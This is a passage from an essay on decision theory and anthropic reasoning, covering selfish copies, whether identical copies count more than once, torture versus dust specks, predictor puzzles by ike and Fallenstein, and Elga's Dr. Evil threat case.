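The physically selfish woman's figure is so low because she has only a one-in-ten chance of being the one woman, out of ten possible women, who exists after heads. This is somewhat strange, because anyone deciding whether to press already knows that she exists. Armstrong himself doubts that a person can reason as if she didn't know that.

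Averaging has the odd result that a choice can depend on how many unaffected people the agent counts. If Beauty averages over outsiders as well as copies, her price for the coupon rises from £1/2 towards £2/3 as the number of outsiders grows. In the torture case, an averager who counts eight bystanders is indifferent, and with nine she presses, although the bystanders lose nothing either way. Armstrong regards this as a familiar weakness of average utilitarianism.

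Armstrong connects Sunday's plan to Monday's choice by assuming that an agent can commit herself to a future decision, unless her future copy forgets the commitment or has different preferences. Selfish copies do have different preferences, because although they may all think "everything to me", each means a different person by "me". So this assumption doesn't cover them, and Armstrong adds the principle that agents should decide alike in any two situations that offer the same linked choices and the same gains. A causal theorist could object that this principle treats the copies' choices as linked from the start. Armstrong answers that every selfish agent would want all the others to follow it, so they can treat it as a deal.

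His anthropic decision theory extends the idea to agents who aren't identical. It rests on what he calls a self-confirming linking, a belief about how two agents' choices are related that comes true if both accept it. For example, if two copies both believe they will choose alike, they will. The belief that they will choose differently doesn't confirm itself, because they would reason identically from it and choose alike anyway. An agent who follows the theory accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, and then maximises expected utility. A selfish agent and an altruistic one often can't link their choices this way, because they would choose differently even if both believed in the link.

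Armstrong presents the theory as the anthropic version of UDT and FDT. The copy in room 1 faces the same difficulty under it. The other nine copies have no choice that could be linked to hers. If she still cares about all ten, the woman's resolution to accept still applies to her. If reading the door has made her care only about herself, the commitment no longer applies, because Armstrong makes an exception for a copy with different preferences.

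### Where selfish values come from

In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai asks how one could build a selfish agent and describes three designs. In the first, the agent's utility depends only on what she perceives. In the second, she has a fixed utility function that contains a detailed description of one person, herself. In the third, her values change as she learns. She starts out caring about everyone, and whenever she observes something, she stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing. For example, reading a number on a door could make her stop caring about nine people who haven't seen that number.

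This last design describes the copy in room 1 almost exactly. Before she looks, she cares about all ten copies, and when she reads "1", she stops caring about the other nine. But an agent built like this won't want to stay that way. She refuses to pay in Dai's coin problem from the previous section, although before the toss she would have wanted to be someone who pays. An agent who cares only about her own perceptions has the same problem. A fixed description of herself would avoid it, but people aren't born with such descriptions in their brains. It would also be little use to the ten copies, since a description of the woman who fell asleep fits them all equally well.

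A case from the discussion of Dai's essay shows that the problem can arise without a predictor. A woman is about to become two copies, one of whom will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for herself and 2 units for the other. Beforehand, the woman thinks she is equally likely to be either copy. She expects 0.5 units from the selfish choice and 1 from the generous one, so she hopes the chooser will be generous. But once the copies exist, a chooser who cares only about her own pleasure will take the 1 unit. So even if the woman cares only about her own pleasure, she has a reason to make herself more generous before she is copied.

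Dai sees several ways to respond. The agent could freeze her present values so that no further observation changes them, decide that observation should never have changed them and rewind to an earlier state, or live with the inconsistency. In the numbered rooms, a copy who freezes her values after reading "1" stays selfish and refuses, while one who rewinds them to before she looked cares about all ten copies and accepts. Rewinding to before her first observation would leave her with no selfishness. Dai doesn't say which response is right, and thinks selfishness may raise as many hard philosophical questions as altruism.

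Dai still counted the problem as open in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023). UDT avoids it by assuming that the agent has no indexical values, meaning values that refer to "me" or "here", but people seem to have them. He also doubted whether UDT was right to treat rival views about Sleeping Beauty as different preferences, and asked where those preferences would come from.

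One reply to the 2023 essay was that it always makes sense to commit in advance to caring about one's copies, so failing to do so is irrational. It compared the selfish copies to someone who plans to save money next month but then spends it, since a rational agent should be able to settle either conflict between versions of itself by internal bargaining. This is a good argument for the woman about to fall asleep, because the commitment cuts her expected loss from 10 to 5. It is much weaker for a copy already in room 1 who never made the commitment and would be bargaining with nine people who have nothing to offer her.

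Derek Parfit's work on personal identity might give her a reason even then. In his Branch Line case, a machine makes a copy of a man on Mars but leaves the original alive on Earth. According to Moore and Gottlieb's summary in *Never forget where you came from*, Parfit concluded that a person can have just as much reason for special concern about a copy who isn't him as about himself. If that is right, w should be close to 1 and the copy in room 1 should accept. If she refuses merely because the copy in room 7 will never remember her torture, she would also have to reject Parfit's verdict on the Branch Line case, since the copy on Mars won't remember what happens to the man on Earth either.

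UDT is more than CDT with concern for one's copies added. In the prisoner's dilemma between copies, a player who wants money only for herself still cooperates under UDT. Concern for copies matters in room 1 because the copy who makes the sacrifice gets nothing back.

### Whether identical copies count more than once

A copy who cares about everybody still needs to know how many losses to count. Dai's *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* imagines that all of humanity lives in a simulation, which 100 computers are running identically and in step. The organisation that runs them is nearly out of money. It can shut down 99 and keep one going until the end of the universe, or take a gamble with a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. The expected number of surviving copies is one in both cases, so someone who just adds up copies should be indifferent.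 Dai would much prefer to keep one for certain, and guesses that most people would too.

His explanation is that extra identical copies don't add much value as long as one survives. Some readers attribute the preference to ordinary caution about risk. But people are cautious with money because the first hundred dollars are worth more to them than the last hundred, so this explanation also depends on later copies being worth less than the first. Another reader suggested adding 50 more copies that are safe whatever happens. The gamble then seems much less alarming, as one would expect if people dread losing the last copy.

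Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or one. He calls the two-experience view Duplication and the one-experience view Unification, and he defends Duplication. Under Unification, copying a brain that is in severe pain adds no pain, so pain is no reason against making the copy. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torturing somebody could be less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists somewhere else.

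He also argues from cosmology. If the universe is infinite, as the evidence he cites suggests it may well be, then every possible human brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere already. Under Unification, nobody could then cause any pain, because every pain would already exist. Unification would also undermine scientific evidence. Somewhere in such a universe, faulty instruments show people a wrong value for the temperature of space. We can usually trust our readings because accurate ones are far more common, but if identical experiences were a single experience, accurate readings would not be more common in any sense.

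Bostrom could find only one explicit defender of Unification, Arnold Zuboff. In *One Self* (1990), Zuboff imagines a person and her duplicate lying side by side while someone exchanges their bodies bit by bit. She doesn't seem to switch places at any stage, yet by the end the two seem to have switched. Zuboff concludes that one person had both bodies all along and will experience both awakenings. Bostrom replies that there are two streams of experience throughout, however one describes the exchange. He also distinguishes the number of experiences from the number of people, since one person might have two indistinguishable pains at once. So Soares's view that two identical copies are both "you" doesn't imply that their pain counts only once.

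Bostrom thinks the number of experiences needn't be whole. He imagines a computer that runs a conscious mind, and splits every wire lengthwise with a sheet of insulation. The sheet stops current from crossing between the halves of a wire to get round a blockage, so the halves work independently, and there are two computers and two streams of experience. If the insulation lets some current through, he argues, the number of experiences can be a fraction between one and two.

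The copies in the numbered rooms aren't identical once they have read their doors, so strict Unification doesn't apply. But suppose the doors of rooms 2 to 10 all read "not 1" and the rooms are otherwise the same. If the nine copies in them count as one, the suffering from refusing is 10 for the copy in room 1 and 10 for the rest, a total of 20. The suffering from accepting is 50, so she should refuse even if she is perfectly unselfish. Adding more copies makes no difference, since 3^^^3 of them would also count as one. Under Duplication, the totals for the ten copies are still 50 if she accepts and 100 if she refuses, so she should accept.

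She should accept only if the nine amount to more than four distinct experiences, or more than 4/9 of an experience each. This is the same threshold as for w, and the two discounts multiply. If she cares 0.6 as much about another copy as about herself, and each copy counts as 0.6 of a separate experience, the combined weight is 0.36 and she refuses, though she would accept under either discount alone.

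In the original rooms, the nine copies differ slightly because they have read different numbers. One reader of Dai's essay held that torturing 50 copies of a mind is no worse than torturing one, and that an extra copy matters only to the extent that it contains different information. By that standard, nine women who differ by one digit count for barely more than one, at least until their lives diverge. Bostrom's objection still applies, because it would be strange if the copy in room 7 could make her own pain count for more by thinking about something unusual.

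### Whether many small harms can outweigh a large one

Even if each copy counts fully, the total of 100 assumes that losses to different people add up, which is what the argument over torture and dust specks is about. Bentham's Bulldog, in his 2026 defence of choosing the torture, relies mainly on a spectrum of cases. It is torture for one person to sit in water at 200 degrees. It seems worse for 100 people to sit in water at 199.99 degrees, and worse again for 10,000 people at 199.98 degrees. After enough steps, a vast number of people sit in water that is only mildly uncomfortable. If each stage is worse than the one before, the last must be worse than the first.

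The number of people is large but far smaller than 3^^^3. Cooling the water to 110 degrees takes 9,000 steps, and multiplying by 100 at each step gives 10^18,000 people. That number's roughly 18,000 digits would fit in a pamphlet.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of two assumptions. The first is that a pain felt by some people is less bad than a slightly milder pain felt by vastly more people. If that is false, then at some point on the scale, an imperceptibly milder pain is never worse, however many people feel it. The second assumption is transitivity: when A is worse than B, and B in turn is worse than C, A must also be worse than C. Without it, a person could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and pay a penny for each swap until she had lost three pence and was back with the option she started with.

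Bentham's Bulldog takes another argument from the philosopher Michael Huemer. It seems better to save everyone on Earth from a stubbed toe than to have a one-in-X chance of saving one person from torture, where X is unimaginably large. Suppose the same choice comes up in X separate galaxies. If preventing the stubbed toes is better in each galaxy, and the galaxies don't affect one another, it should be better in all of them together. But that means preventing a huge number of stubbed toes instead of, on average, one torture. Someone who won't add up small harms can deny that what is better in each galaxy must be better overall, but she then has to explain how distant galaxies can matter to a choice that doesn't affect them.

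The first reader to reply argued that pain doesn't add up this way, just as a trillion low-frequency radio waves can't knock out an electron as one gamma ray can, and a trillion raindrops at 20 degrees never reach the heat of a plasma bolt. He thought specks and torture engage different nerve fibres and brain systems, so no number of specks produces agony. That is surely true of what any one person feels, and nobody who chooses the torture thinks otherwise. The dispute is about whether a world with all those specks in it is worse. Facts about nerve fibres don't settle that, though they do make it less arbitrary to suppose a sharp break somewhere on the scale.

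Copies raise a further problem for people who refuse to add up suffering across persons. Suppose a woman is about to become 3^^^3 copies, and either one copy will be tortured for fifty years or every copy will get a speck of dust in the eye. If she thinks only of herself, she faces either a certain speck or a one-in-3^^^3 chance of torture. People run far greater risks of agony to save themselves a short walk, so she should prefer the policy of torture, and she can reach that answer without adding one person's pain to another's. Those who refuse to add can reply that, from the outside, this isn't a gamble, because one copy is certain to be tortured. But they still have to tell the woman to turn down what looks like an excellent bet for every copy.

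The numbered rooms are a less demanding test, because a loss of 10 is a fifth as bad as the torture rather than a mere speck. A person could hold that no number of specks outweighs torture and still think that nine losses of 10 do.

Some people who choose the specks argue that nearly all of the 3^^^3 people would gladly accept a speck to save a stranger from fifty years of torture. Since these people don't want anyone tortured on their behalf, the argument goes, their specks shouldn't count as a reason to torture the stranger. The usual reply is that each of them has answered a question about only one speck. A hundred generous people might each choose nine hours of torture for themselves over ten hours for a stranger. If it is the same stranger every time, acting on their answers would cause 900 hours of torture to prevent ten.

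That mistake is easier to see with copies. The copy in room 7 might be asked whether she would lose 10 so that the copy in room 1 loses 10 instead of 50. If she cares about both equally and considers only her own loss, she says yes, because her loss of 10 spares the other copy 40. But the other eight reason the same way, so together the nine lose 90 to spare one copy 40. A copy who realises that she is answering for all nine says no. If the nine still agree to accept their losses, the copy in room 1 may be free to refuse the loss of 50 without wronging them, but the ten then lose 100 in total instead of 50.

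## Whether the choice changes the number of copies or only reveals it

There are ten copies in the numbered rooms whatever the one in room 1 decides. In other cases, an agent's choice seems to determine how many copies exist. Suppose she could be sure that she was the only person in the universe if she chose torture, and that a vast number of copies would suffer with her if she chose something milder. If she adds up losses, she might then choose torture. But perhaps her choice doesn't change the number of copies and only tells her what it already was.

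"Newcomb versus dust specks" is a short puzzle about this question. According to GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, a user called ike posted it on 12 May 2016. An agent must either torture everyone in the universe or put a speck of dust in everyone's eye. Either she is alone, or there are 3^^^3 perfect copies of her, too far apart ever to meet, who all face the same choice and all choose alike. A perfect and truthful predictor has declared that she will choose torture if and only if she is alone.

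ike asks what she should do, and then changes the puzzle twice. In the first variant, the predictor made the copies conditional on its prediction. In the second, someone also tells the agent that she is the original. ike doesn't answer any of the three questions. Readers gave the post a score of −2 but left 104 comments, some of them only about which section of the site it was in. ike also edited the post to make clear that each person gets a single speck. If every copy's choice put a speck in every eye, each person would get 3^^^3 of them, and specks would hardly be the milder option.

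Smaller numbers make the puzzle easier to work with. Suppose that there is either one person or a million, with even odds, and that a speck is a loss of 0.001 and torture a loss of 50. (These figures are invented, and the calculations with them are plain arithmetic rather than anything in ike's post.) The total losses are:

| | She is alone | There are a million |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses torture | 50 | 50,000,000 |
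| Everyone chooses specks | 0.001 | 1,000 |

If the declaration is true, only two of the four outcomes can happen: she chooses torture and is alone, or she chooses specks and is one of a million. An agent who treats her choice as evidence, as followers of EDT do, compares 50 with 1,000 and chooses torture. With 3^^^3 copies, the case for torture would look overwhelming.

This reasoning appeals only to someone who adds up losses across people. An agent who averages them, or who cares only about her own suffering and knows she will get whichever outcome she chooses, compares 50 with 0.001 and chooses specks. Even for someone who adds, choosing torture looks suspicious, because specks are better in both columns of the table. She accepts torture in order to be in the left-hand column, and it isn't clear that her choice can put her there.

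### When the number of copies is already fixed

Suppose a coin toss settled the number of people long before the predictor arrived. To compare policies, we also need to know under what conditions the predictor makes the declaration, which ike doesn't specify. A natural assumption is that the predictor first works out what the agent would do on hearing the declaration, and makes it only if it would come true. Otherwise the predictor says nothing, and the agent, who still has to choose, picks specks.

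The first policy is to choose torture on hearing the declaration. If she is alone, the declaration would come true, so the predictor makes it and she is tortured, for a loss of 50. If there are a million people, they would all choose torture on hearing it, which would make it false. So the predictor says nothing, they choose specks, and the total loss is 1,000. The expected loss is ½ × 50 + ½ × 1,000 = 525.

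Another policy is to choose specks on hearing the declaration. If she is alone, the declaration would be false, so she hears nothing, picks specks and loses 0.001. If there are a million people, the declaration is true, so they hear it and choose specks, and the total loss is again 1,000. The expected loss is about 500.

The million people get their specks under both policies. A policy of torture changes only what happens when the agent is alone. She then hears the declaration and is tortured instead of getting a speck. That adds about 25 to the expected loss, and would add the same amount with 3^^^3 copies.

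The assumption that she picks specks when she hears nothing turns out to be harmless, because a follower of UDT 1.1 who chose a complete policy would do that anyway:

| On hearing the declaration | On hearing nothing | Expected total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Specks | Specks | 500 |
| Torture | Specks | 525 |
| Specks | Torture | 525 |
| Torture | Torture | 25,000,025 |

The predictor's rule for speaking matters more. The ranking of the top two policies stays the same if the predictor sometimes keeps quiet when it could truthfully speak, since that only makes the pointless torture rarer. The ranking might change if the predictor could influence the coin.

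An agent who has heard the declaration may still feel that this misses the point. If she chooses specks, she can be certain that a million people have dust in their eyes, and if she chooses torture, she can be certain that there aren't a million such people. A follower of UDT accepts both claims but regards choosing specks as bad news about a coin that has already landed, much as chewing gum was bad news about a gene.

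TDT is harder to apply because the agent updates on the declaration before comparing her options. In her causal graph, arrows run from the node for her computation to every copy's choice and to the predictor's forecast, which in turn affects the declaration. No arrow runs from that node to the coin, so setting the node to "torture" can't cause her to be alone. If q is the probability she now gives to being alone, the expected loss is 50q + 50,000,000(1 − q) for torture and 0.001q + 1,000(1 − q) for specks, so specks are better whatever q is.

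But this comparison includes a case that the predictor's perfect record rules out, in which a million people hear the declaration and then all choose torture. She has observed the declaration, so under TDT she should take it as given, but it also depends on her output, so she should let it vary. Yudkowsky's informal account of the procedure doesn't settle which rule takes priority. If she lets the declaration vary with her output, she again compares 500 with 525 and chooses specks. She would choose torture only if she took the declaration as given and let the number of people change to keep it true. She would then be treating the coin as if it depended on her computation, although the graph has no arrow from her computation to the coin. TDT avoids this same mistake in the gum case.

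### When the predictor makes the copies

In ike's first variant, the predictor forecasts the agent's choice before any copies exist. If it forecasts torture, it leaves her alone, and if it forecasts specks, it makes 999,999 copies of her. The graph now has a path from her computation through the forecast to the number of people. A policy of torture leads to a loss of 50 and a policy of specks to a loss of 1,000, so an agent who adds up losses and follows TDT, UDT or FDT should choose her own torture.

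| Agent who adds up losses | A coin fixed the number | The forecast fixed the number |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Specks | Specks |
| EDT | Torture | Torture |
| TDT (on the more natural readings) | Specks | Torture |
| UDT | Specks | Torture |

A follower of EDT treats the two versions the same, because choosing torture is equally good evidence of being alone in both. A follower of CDT also treats them the same, because any copies already exist when she chooses. A choice made now can settle how many people there are in the same way that a choice in Newcomb's problem can settle whether the box contains the million dollars.

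In a discussion of Soares and Carlsmith's exchange, Nesov gives an example in which the agent's existence depends on her choice. There are five rooms, numbered on the outside, and any copy inside writes a whole number on a blackboard. A room contains a copy only if the number she would write is within one of the number on the door. If the agent's policy is to write 3, there are copies in rooms 2, 3 and 4. If her policy is to write 1, there are copies only in rooms 1 and 2, and if it is to write 10, there are none. Describing this as one copy controlling the others would be odd, because none of them is sure to exist until the policy is settled. Nesov takes such cases as a reason to think of the agent as the algorithm that all the copies run.

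The case for torture in ike's variant depends on how many copies the predictor would make. A million specks add up to 1,000, and 50,000 specks add up to 50, so with fewer than 50,000 people she should choose specks. It also depends on counting identical pains separately. The copies are perfect and have had exactly the same experiences, so on the view Bostrom calls Unification, a million specks are a single experience of a speck, and torture is plainly worse.

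A more serious problem is that the copies have lives as well as specks. Suppose that, apart from the speck, the agent values the existence of each extra copy at v. A policy of specks is then better than torture when

999,999 × v − 1,000 > −50

which is true whenever v is above about 0.00095. That is slightly less than the harm of one speck, so a copy's life hardly needs to contain anything good. If the copies can expect ordinary human lives, an agent who adds up happiness as well as suffering should choose specks and be glad that there are so many people.

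People who give no weight to the happiness of those who would not otherwise exist may also find the torture hard to justify, because it benefits nobody. In the numbered rooms, nine women exist whatever happens, and each is better off if the copy in room 1 accepts. Here, if the agent accepts torture, the 999,999 women she spares a speck never exist. The torture makes sense if preventing a speck is a reason not to create someone, while the good in that person's life counts for little or nothing. It also makes sense if the copies' lives would be bad on balance.

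### Being told that one is the original

In ike's second variant, the agent learns that she is the original. This makes no difference to someone who counts everybody's losses equally, since the totals are still 50 and 1,000. The copies can't truthfully be told the same thing, so a policy could give them a separate instruction, but that doesn't help. If the original's policy is to choose specks, the predictor makes the copies, and their best choice is then also specks.

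It can reverse a selfish agent's preference. Before she hears the message, she might reason like Armstrong's physically selfish Beauty, who cares only about her own body and counts a world without it as worth 0. If the policy is torture, only one of the million possible women exists, so her chance of being that woman is one in a million, and her expected loss is 50 / 1,000,000 = 0.00005. If the policy is specks, she certainly exists and loses 0.001. Torture looks like the better policy, although this comparison assigns no value to her being alive. Once she knows that she is the original, she compares a certain loss of 50 with a certain loss of 0.001 and wants specks. The message affects her in the same way that the number on the door affects the copy in room 1.

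A case in *the iless eye*, a LessWrong discussion of copying, isolates this effect by keeping the number of copies at two. A person is copied, and the results are randomly labeled A and B. A gets a button and will be tortured if she pushes it, but B will be tortured if she doesn't. Before the copying, someone who thinks she is equally likely to become A or B faces a 50% chance of torture whatever A does, so she has no selfish reason to prefer either policy. Once she learns that she is A, she has a very strong selfish reason not to push the button.

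Another participant in that discussion rejected the 50% chance. He argued that both people will remember expecting to be copied, so he expects with certainty to be the copy and with certainty to be the original. In *notes on can you control the past*, Soares takes a similar view of someone waiting to look at a quantum coin, even if the coin is 99.99999% biased towards heads. On such a view, it wouldn't matter that the copies outnumber the original by almost a million to one. There would have been no fact before the message about which of them the agent was, so she wouldn't have discovered that she had been the original all along. But she would still have to decide what to do now that "me" refers to the original alone.

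The message also causes trouble for an agent who treats it as evidence about her own choice. Suppose she initially gives herself a 1% chance of choosing torture, and reasons as if she were equally likely to be any of the people who exist. She was certain to be the original if she is going to choose torture, since she is then alone, but had only a one-in-a-million chance of being the original if she is going to choose specks. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that she will choose torture are now 0.01 to 0.00000099, or about 10,000 to 1. So she becomes almost certain that she will choose torture before considering any reason for it. A follower of UDT doesn't draw this conclusion, because under either policy there is exactly one original, who hears the message.

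### The red button

Fallenstein, who wrote *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* with Soares, devised a case with the same structure as ike's original puzzle but no copies. A woman wakes in 2100. A predictor kidnapped her and some of her friends in 2014, kept them in suspension, and now hands her a box with a red button. If she presses it, the predictor will slowly torture them all to death. If she doesn't, they can live fairly normal and happy lives. The predictor adds that one of two things has happened. Either humanity survived the development of superintelligent machines and the predictor forecast that she would press the button, or humanity wiped itself out and the predictor forecast that she wouldn't. In any other situation, it would have woken her at the same time but not given her a button.

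Fallenstein thinks the agent obviously shouldn't press the button to save humanity, since nothing she does in 2100 affects whether humanity survived. But an agent who updates in the most straightforward way, using what Fallenstein calls naive Bayesian decision theory, will press it. For each policy, this agent asks how likely humanity is to have survived, given that she has the button and follows that policy.

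To put numbers on this, suppose that humanity had an even chance of surviving, that its survival is worth 1,000, that the torture costs 1, and that the predictor is wrong 1% of the time. Fallenstein's own version uses symbols for most of these quantities. Now imagine that the case happens 200 times, and that humanity survives in 100 of them:

| | Survived, button | Survived, no button | Wiped out, button | Wiped out, no button |
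|---|---|---|---|---|
| She would press | 99 | 1 | 1 | 99 |
| She wouldn't press | 1 | 99 | 99 | 1 |

The naive agent looks only at the cases in which she gets a button. If she would press, humanity survived in 99 of those 100 cases, so pressing is worth 0.99 × 1,000 − 1 = 989. If she wouldn't press, humanity survived in one of them, so not pressing is worth 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. She presses, and would even if the torture subtracted 900 instead of 1.

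An updateless agent considers all 200 cases. Humanity survives in 100 of them whatever her policy is, and she gets a button in half of the cases under either policy. Pressing is therefore worth 500 − ½ × 1 = 499.5 and not pressing is worth 500, so she doesn't press the button.

ike's puzzle works in the same way, with being alone in place of humanity's survival and the declaration in place of the button. In both cases, the agent finds herself facing the choice only if her decision would match a fact that it can't influence. That makes her decision excellent evidence about the fact. A similar thing happens with restaurants that stay open only if they have either good food or a good location. Among restaurants that have survived, a bad location is a sign of good food, but no owner could improve the cooking by moving to a worse street.

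One reader asked Fallenstein whether this differed in principle from the smoking lesion, a standard problem that works like the gum case. In both, an agent who treats her choice as evidence goes wrong by trying to produce good news. But the gene in the gum case makes people fond of gum, while humanity's survival doesn't give anyone an urge to press a button. The correlation exists only because the predictor selects who gets a button. The woman therefore can't explain it away by noticing a craving, as the tickle defence suggests for the gum.

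Another reader thought that pressing was right, at least for anyone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The reply in effect applied Yudkowsky's test for distinguishing Newcomb's problem from the chewing-gum problem, which is whether she would benefit from committing to a choice before the story begins. Committing to press the button doesn't make humanity any more likely to survive. It only changes when she gets the button and whether the predictor then tortures her. The test also separates the two versions of ike's puzzle. Resolving to choose torture can't change how a coin has already landed, but it does stop a predictor from making copies if the predictor is waiting for a forecast of the choice.

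The case also complicates the common argument for one-boxing that one-boxers end up richer. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which the player can see what is in both boxes. He thinks it is rational to take both, because that always brings $1,000 more, even though almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million. He objects to the way Yudkowsky and Soares judge a way of behaving by how well it turns out for those who follow it. Someone who applied that standard only to women holding a red button would have to recommend pressing it, because 99% of the pressers live in a world where humanity survived.

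A supporter of FDT can reply that the comparison has to include the women who never get a button. When they are included, pressers do slightly worse. In the game with transparent boxes, one-boxers still do better when everyone is counted, because the forecast determines where the money goes. This is a good reply to the red-button case, but it doesn't answer Schwarz, because the woman who can see a million dollars in front of her may still ask why she should care how people like her do on average.

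The argument doesn't depend on torture, and several of Fallenstein's readers complained that the example was needlessly upsetting. Fallenstein apologised and agreed that paying a dollar would have made the point just as well. In another reply, a commenter who was evidently Yudkowsky regretted having made the same mistake in the site's early days and passed it on to others. With a dollar at stake, the naive agent's reasoning sounds less monstrous but is just as flawed, because she pays for what feels like the survival of humanity without making humanity any safer.

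### Can updating be repaired?

Naive updating might fail only because of how it handles cases in which the agent's policy affects what she observes. Let m(w, π) be 1 if she has the button in world w under policy π, and 0 if she doesn't. The naive agent maximises

Σ P(w) × m(w, π) × U(w, π) / Σ P(w) × m(w, π)

The m in the numerator removes every world where she has no button, and the denominator rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1. An updateless agent maximises Σ P(w) × U(w, π), without m.

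Fallenstein considers a simple repair, in which the agent rules out a world only if no policy would give her a button there. This gives the right answer here. Whether or not humanity survived, and whether or not the predictor is about to make a mistake, there is always one policy under which she gets a button. She therefore rules out no worlds, compares 499.5 with 500, and doesn't press. Fallenstein still finds the rule ad hoc, because its results can depend on which actions are on the agent's list. Adding an option she would never take could bring back a world she had ruled out, and so change her choice between the other two options.

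Fallenstein calls the more principled repair pseudo-Bayesian decision theory. The agent treats worlds where she has no button as possible, rather than impossible, but doesn't care what happens in them. She maximises Σ P(w) × m(w, π) × U(w, π), which is the naive formula without its denominator. When her policy doesn't affect whether she faces the choice, the denominator is the same for every policy, so she chooses as an ordinary Bayesian would.

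Removing the denominator doesn't help with the red button. The agent gets a button in half of the cases under either policy, so the denominator is ½ for both, and removing it only halves the values. Pressing is now worth 494.5 and not pressing is worth 5. The agent accepts that she can't change whether humanity survives, but she can make sure that the worlds she cares about are mostly ones where it does.

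Someone might have such preferences. If so, Fallenstein says, pressing would be right for her, and UDT would recommend it once her utility function described what she wanted. But she would have to be selfish in a very peculiar way, with no concern even for a version of herself who was exactly like her until five seconds ago and then didn't get a button.

If the formula is only meant as a way of updating, it has a different fault. Adding a constant to the utility of every outcome normally doesn't change an agent's choices. But pseudo-Bayesian decision theory assigns zero utility to every world in which the agent isn't there to choose, so it matters whether the other worlds are above or below zero. Suppose a predictor creates an agent only if she will press a button. She presses it if the resulting world has positive utility and doesn't if it has negative utility, so adding a constant can reverse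 her choice. Fallenstein can't find anything in the ordinary idea of updating that determines how good it is not to exist.

One reader worried that the theory would lead to quantum suicide, in which someone who believes in many worlds arranges to survive only in those where she gets what she wants. Whether the theory leads there also depends on the zero point. She loses a great deal by disappearing from most worlds if an ordinary life is worth more than zero, but gains if it is worth less.

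Dai asked about agents between the two extremes, who care somewhat less about worlds where they don't face the choice but don't ignore them. He applied this to the "counterfactual mugging", a coin problem that Nesov introduced in 2009 and that Dai had used to illustrate UDT. He cut the prize to 101 dollars and kept the payment at 100. A fully updateless agent pays, but an agent who cares less about the world where the coin landed the other way pays only if her weight on that world is above 100/101, or about 0.99.

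An even smaller discount is enough to make her press the red button. Let k be the weight she gives to worlds where she has no button. Pressing is worth 494.5 + 5k and not pressing is worth 5 + 495k, so she leaves the button alone only if k is above about 0.999. An agent who cared 0.2% less about those worlds would accept torture for nothing, so simply discounting them is not much of a compromise.

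Dai's other suggestion, which works better, is to divide the utility function into a part about other people, which stays updateless, and a part about oneself, which changes with observation. The woman with the button then values humanity's survival at 500 under either policy, and her concern for herself gives her a reason not to press. The same division favors specks in ike's original puzzle, because when a coin fixed the number of copies, a policy of choosing torture doesn't spare the others anything. In the numbered rooms, however, the division makes the weight w matter again. The copy in room 1 still wants the others to do well, but after reading the number on her door she has to weigh that against a loss she now knows will be hers.

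Fallenstein concluded that trying to update is hopeless in general, and recommended UDT. When all the influence in a situation is causal, a follower of UDT makes the same choices as someone who updates, so little is lost in everyday life. But followers of UDT must give weight to versions of themselves who don't exist. Fallenstein calls them "l-zombies" (logical zombies), meaning conscious experiences that are mathematically possible but that nobody physically has.

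What a nonexistent person would do can matter because a predictor may be able to work it out without simulating her. Suppose the coin toss in the counterfactual mugging happened a million years ago, and the opposite result would have led the predictor to make the sky green. Fallenstein once argued that people who have always seen a blue sky should refuse to pay, since nobody has ever had a reason to become someone who would pay. The later view is that they should pay. If the sky had been green, people with memories of a blue one wouldn't exist, but the predictor's conclusion about what they would do could still affect the people who did exist. A person therefore can't rely on "I am conscious, so I must exist" when the conclusion she draws from it also determines what the predictor expects of people who don't exist.

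One reader thought the agent doesn't need to forget so much. She can know that the sky is blue, provided she commits before learning how the colour of the sky is connected with her choice and its results. This would be a less demanding kind of updatelessness, though she would need a way to decide which facts to set aside.

ike's puzzle has an l-zombie of its own. If the agent is alone and would choose specks on hearing the declaration, nobody ever hears it. The predictor merely works out what she would do if she did. Suppose that this imaginary listener would reason that a truthful predictor has spoken, that torture must therefore mean she is alone, and that she should choose it to spare the others. The predictor could then make the declaration truthfully, and a real woman, alone in the universe, would choose torture to spare people who were never there.

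## Threats to torture copies

Someone who wants something from the agent could create copies of her, or threaten to, and torture them unless she complies. If she can't tell whether she is one of the copies, even a purely selfish agent has a reason to give in, and the threatener can strengthen that reason by making more copies. In contrast, nobody in the numbered rooms cares what the agent chooses, and neither does the predictor in ike's puzzle.

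### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

The standard example comes from philosopher Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, ready to launch a bomb that will destroy the Earth, when the Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message saying that it has just put a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, so both are now reading the message. If Dup does whatever corresponds to surrendering within the next ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise, it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows the Force never sends false or misleading messages.

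The Force can't reach Dr. Evil, and he doesn't care about Dup. Before the message, he might have planned to ignore such a threat, reasoning that any duplicate would mistake himself for Dr. Evil and that this would be the duplicate's bad luck. Elga thinks Dr. Evil can't reason that way after reading the message. He is now sure that he is one of two people in exactly the same state, with the same memories of growing up as a young evil mastermind, and that only one of them is on the moon.

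Under Elga's principle of indifference, similar predicaments deserve equal credence, or degree of belief. A predicament is a possible world together with a particular person at a particular time in it. Two predicaments are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the people in them can't tell them apart. The principle therefore requires someone to give even odds to being a deluded brain in a vat only if they believe that the brain exists in their own world and is in the same state as them. It doesn't apply to a brain that exists only in another possible world.

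Dr. Evil should therefore think he is equally likely to be Dr. Evil or Dup. Suppose that torture is a loss of 50 and giving up his plans is a loss of 20 (invented figures, like all those in the calculations below). The expected loss is ½ × 50 = 25 if he refuses and ½ × 20 = 10 if he surrenders. Elga concludes that he ought to surrender.

The copy in room 1 is in trouble because she learns which copy she is. Dr. Evil has the opposite problem, because after reading the message he no longer knows which one he is. Before that, if he is certain he is the man on the moon and cares only about that man, he would gladly bind himself to refuse, even though the same resolution would get Dup tortured.

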